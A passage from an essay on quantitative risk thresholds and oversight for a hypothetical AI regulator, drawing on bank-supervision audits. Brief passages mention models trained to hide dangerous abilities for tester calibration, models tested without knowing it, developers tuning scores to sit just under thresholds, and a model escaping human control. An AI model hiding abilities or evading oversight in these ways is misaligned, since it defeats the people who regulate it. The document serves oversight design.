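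Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Their report finds that existing thresholds for intolerable risk are mostly expressed in words or capabilities. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in the ability to make biological weapons identifies a real danger, but an agency cannot enforce it consistently. Jackson and colleagues want to replace such phrases with measurable probabilities.

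Checking an AI system against a numerical limit is difficult because current risk models cover only the scenarios their builders chose, so a model's total may be a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is good enough for comparing safeguards or finding the most dangerous routes to harm, but it is poorly suited to setting thresholds, because an agency that wants assurance of safety needs an upper bound. If the modelled scenarios alone add up to more than the limit, the model can show that a system exceeds it. The model cannot show that a system complies, because scenarios left out of it could push the total over the limit.

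More detailed models are not necessarily better. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Most models assume the factors are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. New Zealand's estimate of how often banking crises occur depended heavily on the same kind of assumption. Some participants suspected that extra detail would give a false sense of accuracy when the data were poor.

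The participants did not agree on how to validate a model of events that have never happened, but they suggested partial checks. Modellers can vary each input to see which ones matter, or compare part of a model with the results of an experiment, such as a trial of how much AI helps novice hackers. They can keep a register of assumptions and revise the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI. An agency could also commission several models with different structures. If the models produced different estimates of the total risk but the same ranking of safeguards, the agency could still decide which safeguard to require first.

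Some of the people who wrote the report build these models and have an interest in agencies adopting them, which makes their admission that the models are weak at setting thresholds more credible. The report also recommends that organisations not audit developers to which they have previously provided services.

### How well experts forecast rare harms

Risk models and safety cases both depend on expert judgement where data are lacking. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. AI already had some of these abilities, according to *Forecasting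 Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*. The experts' estimates returned to about 0.3% if developers added safeguards and screening of DNA orders became mandatory.

The increase of 1.2 percentage points, or about 1 in 83 a year, is 60 times the frequency at which Britain's HSE regards an accident with only 50 deaths as intolerable at a single site. Regulators will not soon learn from experience whether the experts are right, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely either way. The chance would be 97% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 86% if it were 1.5%.

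Forecasts of experiments are easier to check. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI helped 153 novices with laboratory work, and forecasters predicted the result. Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, "superforecasters" (people with proven records of accurate prediction) did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After the trial, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large epidemic in 2028.

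The forecasters also judged that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double. An agency needs this kind of conversion to connect a laboratory result to a limit on deaths, but the trial did not test the conversion. The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts, which made the estimates easier to use but not necessarily more accurate.

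In an earlier, broader tournament in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events related to AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well. The superforecasters' advantage in the laboratory study may therefore not carry over to other subjects. The 38 questions covered short-term matters such as AI test scores and renewable energy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so doing well on them does not show that a forecaster can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

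Estimates vary most for the most extreme harm. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares estimates from 1,321 AI researchers with those from language models. Even without the highest and lowest 5%, the researchers' estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so an agency could more than triple its estimate by using the mean instead of the median. Most of the language models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' closer agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because developers train them on much of the same text.

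### What an auditor can check

An auditor could examine most of the steps that lead to an estimate of catastrophic risk:

| Part of the estimate | What an auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Rerun the calculation and check whether the developer changed the method after seeing the result | Whether the scenarios include the main dangers |
| Inputs | Trace test scores to the original records and read the experts' reasons | Whether the experts are right |
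| Forecasts of smaller incidents | Compare predicted and actual numbers | Whether catastrophes follow the same pattern |
| Surrogate measures | Repeat the tests and count breaches | How much harm a breach would lead to |
| Frequency of catastrophe | Very little before one happens | The true figure |

The statistics of testing are most helpful for surrogate measures. If an agency requires that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a safeguard succeed, 300 independent attempts without a success are enough to support a claim of compliance at the usual 95% confidence level. The auditor would still have to design varied attacks and hide from the model, as far as possible, that it was being tested.

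Auditors can use smaller incidents to check the accuracy of a developer's forecasts. If a risk model predicts 20 damaging AI-assisted cyberattacks a year and 60 occur, something in the model is wrong. To detect the error, the auditor has to find out about the attacks and tell whether AI played a part. This can be difficult because companies often hide successful attacks, and investigators may not know which tools the attackers used.

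Even an accurate record of small incidents is little help in estimating how often large ones will happen. Suppose 100 AI-assisted attacks a year each cause at least $1 million of damage. If attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage, one causing at least $1 billion of damage will happen about once in ten years; if they become about 32 times rarer, about once in 300 years. Both patterns fit the same number of small attacks, so the auditor would need data on medium-sized attacks to choose between them, and would still have to assume that the pattern continued for larger ones.

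If a developer claimed a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in a million and a catastrophe followed within ten years, the claim would almost certainly have been wrong, because it implied only a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe in that time. An auditor would learn almost nothing from ten years without a catastrophe, because that outcome would be 99.999% likely if the claim were true and 99.9% likely if the real risk were a hundred times higher.

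## A worked draft for an AI agency

The author wrote the statement below as an illustration for an imagined agency. No government has adopted it, and its figures come from other industries or from the author. The agency has 60 technical staff and reviews about 20 frontier models a year from five developers. It can delay a release, or restrict who may use a model, for up to 90 days at a time. The draft roughly follows Balan and Zamil's five steps for bank supervisors and adds a limit on harm to society.

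### The statement

> *Part A: Limit on harm to society. This part has no force until the legislature enacts it.*
>
> Together, the models under the agency's authority may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people anywhere in the world. For each tenfold increase in deaths, up to a million, the permitted chance falls tenfold.
>
> Some dangers could plausibly cause harm but have no usable estimate, because independent estimates differ by more than a factor of 100 or because the event could kill more than a million people. In these cases the agency will allow a release only if the developer can detect the danger and withdraw the model within 24 hours. Any restriction on this ground ends after 90 days unless the agency publishes its reasons for renewing it.
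>
> *Part B: The agency's own failures.*
>
> The agency will not find every dangerous ability, and it will sometimes restrict a model that was safe. Its leaders take responsibility for the levels below. They will support staff who kept to these levels and recorded their reasons, even if a decision turns out to be wrong.

| Failure | Appetite | Key risk indicator and limit | What happens on a breach |
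|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a dangerous ability | Very low | Testers miss no more than 2 of the 40 dangerous abilities that an outside team hides in trial models each year | The agency retests every model it cleared in the past six months and reports to the legislature within 30 days |
| Acting late | Low | The agency decides within 5 working days of a credible warning in at least 19 cases out of 20, and always within 10 | The head of the agency takes over the case and must decide the next day |
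| Restricting a model needlessly | Moderate | Completed tests show that no more than 5 of the last 12 restrictions were unnecessary | Outside reviewers examine the tests and safety margins, while current restrictions stay in place |
| Losing in court | High for lawsuits, low for exceeding its powers | Courts overturn no more than 2 decisions in three years | Outside lawyers review the defeats, and the agency changes its guidance or asks the legislature for clearer powers |
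| Leaking sensitive information | Very low | No confirmed leaks, and the agency cancels access within 24 hours for at least 98% of staff who leave or change jobs | The agency tells the developer within 24 hours and tests only on developers' premises until outsiders have checked its security |

### Reasons for the levels

The figure in Part A extends HSE's line for a single industrial site, which permits an accident with 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years. The draft allows the national AI industry as much risk as ten such sites. The multiple of ten is arbitrary, and an elected legislature has a better claim than an agency to choose it. For 100,000 deaths, the limit is 1 in a million a year. The increase that biosecurity experts forecast for AI without safeguards, 1.2 percentage points a year, is 12,000 times that. They forecast almost no increase with safeguards and DNA screening,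 but no survey of experts could detect an increase as small as 1 in a million. The agency could therefore use the limit to argue that a model without these protections was intolerable, but it could not use it to prove that a protected model complied.

The appetite for missing a dangerous ability is very low because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. It is not zero, because 60 people cannot test everything. To measure how much they miss, an outside team would train some models to hide a dangerous ability and mix them with harmless ones. Testers with a true miss rate of 2% would breach the limit by chance about one year in 20, and testers with a rate of 15% would stay within it about as rarely, so the indicator separates good testers from poor ones fairly well. However, planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than those that emerge in ordinary training.

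The deadline for acting draws on the experience of American bank supervisors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated the March 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that supervisors had identified problems at the two banks as early as 2018 but did not take enforcement action. The Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating a problem often lacked measurable criteria, which may have contributed to the delay. American law forces supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls, but that can happen long after other signs of trouble appear. Silicon Valley Bank's assets, for example, grew 198% from 2019 to 2021, against a median of 33% at similar banks. Harmful incidents would be a similarly late sign of trouble with AI, so the agency's five days start with a worrying test result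 or a credible report from a developer's employee.

A moderate appetite for needless restriction is reasonable because the agency can reverse a delay of a few weeks, though the delay still burdens customers and the developer. A restriction counts as needless if it ends before testing is complete, because otherwise the agency could improve its record by leaving tests unfinished.

Under the draft, the agency accepts lawsuits and a few defeats, because an agency that never lost might be acting only in the easiest cases. The draft limits the number of defeats rather than the percentage, because a percentage would mean little if the agency faced only five lawsuits in three years.

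The draft sets a very low appetite for leaks because the agency would hold dangerous test material and perhaps copies of unreleased models. A strict statement does not secure this material by itself. Canada's OSFI has no appetite for a material breach of confidentiality, yet in the *Audit of Supervision Small and Medium Sized Banks (SMSBs)* its internal auditors still saw room for stronger controls on sensitive information. Management's action plans for that audit cover control of access to restricted files, with a milestone in each quarter of 2026–27. OSFI's *Audit of Cyber Security Governance and Risk Management* called for clearer roles and better escalation of information to executives, at a time of limited resources and fast-changing risks. The agency can measure its compliance with the draft's 24-hour rule on access before a leak happens.

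### A model just under the threshold

Suppose the agency requires strong safeguards once a model can solve 50% of a set of problems about making pathogens. The agency's testers planned to try 400 problems over three weeks, but the developer delivered the model late, so the testers finished only 100. The model solved 47. The developer wants to release it in a week and points out that 47% is below the threshold.

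With only 100 problems, the 95% range for the model's true score runs from about 37% to 57%. Counting only sampling error, there is about a one in four chance that the true score is above 50%. Earlier models gained about six points once testers learned to prompt them well. If this one gains as much, the chance rises to about three in four.

Under its published rule, the agency takes the top of the range, adds any expected gain that testers have not yet measured, and compares the result with the threshold. The result here is 63%, so the agency treats the model as over the threshold for now. A developer that cuts a test short makes its model harder to clear under this rule. On 100 problems, only a score of 34% or less would have cleared the model, but if the testers finish all 400 and do the prompting work themselves, a score as high as 45% will clear it.

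Under its deadline for action, the agency must decide within five working days, before the planned release. Because it also tries to avoid needless restriction, it looks for the mildest measure that would work. It lets the developer supply the model to 30 vetted customers, with filters on biological questions, and delays general release for 21 days while testing continues. Limiting customers in this way has a precedent. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer. The 21 days would also fit within the voluntary American review window, which Tech Times put at 30 days.

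The agency first asks the developer to agree to the restriction. If the developer refuses and threatens to sue, the agency imposes the restriction after its lawyers check that it has the power to do so. In its letter, the agency explains what evidence would lead it to lift or extend the restriction. This copies OSFI, which, according to Wealth Professional, tells a troubled bank's board what would improve the bank's rating and what could worsen it. A contractor offers to save time by running the remaining tests on its own computers. The agency refuses because of the risk of a leak, and loses two days.

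If the final score is 44%, the restriction ends early and counts as one of the five unnecessary restrictions the agency may impose in twelve. It was still a sensible precaution on the evidence available, which is why the limit on unnecessary restrictions isn't zero. If the final score is 52%, the developer must show that its safeguards work before general release. The agency uses the limit in Part A earlier, when it sets the threshold. It doesn't apply that limit directly to this decision, because nobody could calculate one model's share of a 1-in-10,000 risk within a week.

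### What to publish

The agency would publish the limit and its derivation, the appetite levels, the rule for margins and each year's indicator results, including breaches. It would withhold the test problems, the areas that testers had skipped and any flaw that a developer had not yet fixed. It would keep its dealings with a developer confidential until the decision, then publish a summary within six months. OSFI keeps its communications with banks confidential so that it can engage with them early and fully. This confidentiality would prevent outsiders from checking a decision when it mattered most, and a developer's competitors from knowing whether that developer had received special treatment.

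Keeping everything secret does more harm, because developers can't plan for rules they haven't seen and legislators can't hold an agency to them. The White House's testing framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it or whether companies under it could share models with foreign governments.

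### When to revise

OSFI's three years between revisions would be too long for an AI agency, which needs to review different parts of its statement on different schedules. In the draft, the legislature reviews Part A every five years, and the agency's leaders review the appetite levels every year. Staff review the tests and indicators every three months, or as soon as a model solves 80% of a test, because the test can then measure little further progress.

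Frequent revision makes it easier to loosen a rule without anyone noticing. The agency would therefore publish the old and new versions of every rule it changed side by side, with the reason, and could not relax a threshold while a model that would benefit was under review. That restriction might keep a bad threshold in force for some weeks after everyone had recognised the mistake.

A loss of staff would also trigger a review. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and supervises many banks, lost 20% of its staff in 2025, and its office that supervises complex banks lost roughly the same share. The FDIC's inspector general warned of the consequences, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. An agency that lost a fifth of its testers could not honestly keep a "very low" appetite for the risk of missing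 dangers unless it reviewed fewer models. If the imagined agency's technical staff fell by more than 10%, its leaders would have 30 days to narrow its work or announce a higher appetite.

### Keeping a limit from becoming a target

Developers who know the threshold can train a model to score just below it. To make this harder, the agency keeps the problems secret and replaces a quarter of them every three months. A second team also reviews any score within ten points of the threshold. Changing the problems makes scores harder to compare over time, so the agency would have to run some older models on each new set.

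The agency's own staff may also game the numbers. They could reduce missed dangers by restricting nearly everything, or reduce needless restrictions by clearing nearly everything, so leaders should never judge a team on either indicator alone. Managers could also change an awkward finding before anyone counted it. In GAO's *Bank Supervision* (November 2024), a second report on the bank failures, FDIC examiners said managers sometimes altered their reports without consulting them or recording the change. In the imagined agency, a manager could overrule the testers but would have to leave their original finding on file, where an auditor could see it.

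### Dangers nobody can estimate

Part A gives no probability for dangers such as a model that escapes human control, because an invented figure would look more reliable than it was. The ECB made a similar point when auditors criticised how it linked extra capital to each bank's risks, replying that quantifying every risk precisely could create a "false sense of precision" (ECB (2023)).

The draft instead asks whether the developer could detect the danger and withdraw the model within a day. A company can demonstrate this in a drill. But the rule would in practice ban the open release of any model with such a danger, because nobody can withdraw files that people have downloaded. The rule also offers no protection from harm done in less than a day. Because serious estimates of AI risk often differ by a factor of 100, the agency might apply this exception more often than it applies its numerical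 limit.

The 90-day expiry forces the agency to justify its caution regularly. But an understaffed agency could accept a grave danger merely by failing to renew a restriction. A legislature more worried about this than about needless delay could reverse the default, so that restrictions stay in force until the agency lifts them.

### Who would audit the agency

Internal auditors could check the indicators every month, but they would work for the leaders whose decisions they were reviewing. The agency would therefore also need an outside auditor that reports to the legislature and has technical staff cleared to see confidential models. The national audit office is the natural choice, with help from specialists who do not work for the developers.

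The European Court of Auditors' 2023 report on the ECB is a useful model for auditing an AI agency. The auditors examined the ECB's 2021 review of banks and a sample of ten banks with many bad loans, out of about 110 that the ECB supervised (Mediaconnect). Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB’s management of bank credit risk* (2023) reported that this was the first such audit since the ECB agreed in 2019 to share data on individual banks. An AI agency's auditor would need similar access, written into law before the agency has made mistakes it might want to hide.

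The auditors found the ECB's assessments of credit risk generally good, but its response to them was weak. It set lenient capital requirements for the riskiest banks and did not systematically use its powers when banks lacked sound data on their bad loans. An audit that checked only the quality of the analysis would have missed this, so an AI agency's auditor should also check what the agency decided after each worrying test result.

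The ECB accepted six of the recommendations, partly accepted two and rejected one, which concerned its supervisors' staffing and budget, though it conceded that in 2021 it could not find staff for 10% of its priority investigations in one category and 26% in another. It defended its gradual approach by pointing out that banks' bad loans, which stood at €866 billion when it published its guidance in early 2017, had fallen by 48% by the end of 2020. The auditors gave the ECB partial credit for the fall in older bad loans. An AI agency accused of leniency about catastrophic risk could not defend itself this way, because a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that its approach was working.

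EU finance ministers then took a position between the two. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report 12/2023* (2023), they asked for regular progress reports but wanted to preserve supervisors' judgement and avoid "automaticity and red tape". The draft makes the same compromise by having most breaches in Part B lead to a compulsory review rather than a fixed penalty.

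GAO's November 2024 audit is newer and used more kinds of evidence. The auditors analysed data on problems that three American supervisors had raised with banks from 2018 to 2022, read examination documents from 60 institutions and interviewed 109 examiners. They learned from the interviews that managers had altered reports, which the documents alone might not have revealed. They also found that the FDIC had no central system for tracking its less serious recommendations to banks and did not require its managers overseeing large banks to rotate. The 60 institutions were not chosen to represent all banks.

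The OCC, the agency that stopped using its risk appetite statement, did best. GAO found that it generally followed its procedures for escalating problems, which included recording disagreements between examiners and their supervisors. The audit did not examine the statement, so it cannot show how useful such documents are, but it suggests that an agency can escalate problems consistently without one.

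The FDIC built a tracking system but rejected compulsory rotation, arguing that its case managers were themselves a defence against capture by the banks. For an AI agency, rotation would have the further drawback of moving scarce specialists away from the models they knew best. The Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations it received. By June 2026 it had implemented none of the five that GAO had given priority a year earlier (GAO, *Priority Open Recommendations*, 2026). The FDIC had implemented one of four in the same period (GAO's companion report, *Priority Open Recommendations*, 2026). In August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still evaluating the escalation procedures that GAO had criticised in March 2024 (GAO).

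Two years is too long for an agency whose subject changes within months. The imagined agency would have to accept or reject each recommendation within 60 days and set a date for any change. If a change were still unfinished after six months, the agency's head would have to explain why to the legislature in public. Every year the auditors would examine ten release decisions, including the closest to a threshold. They would also rerun some of the tests and interview testers without their managers present.
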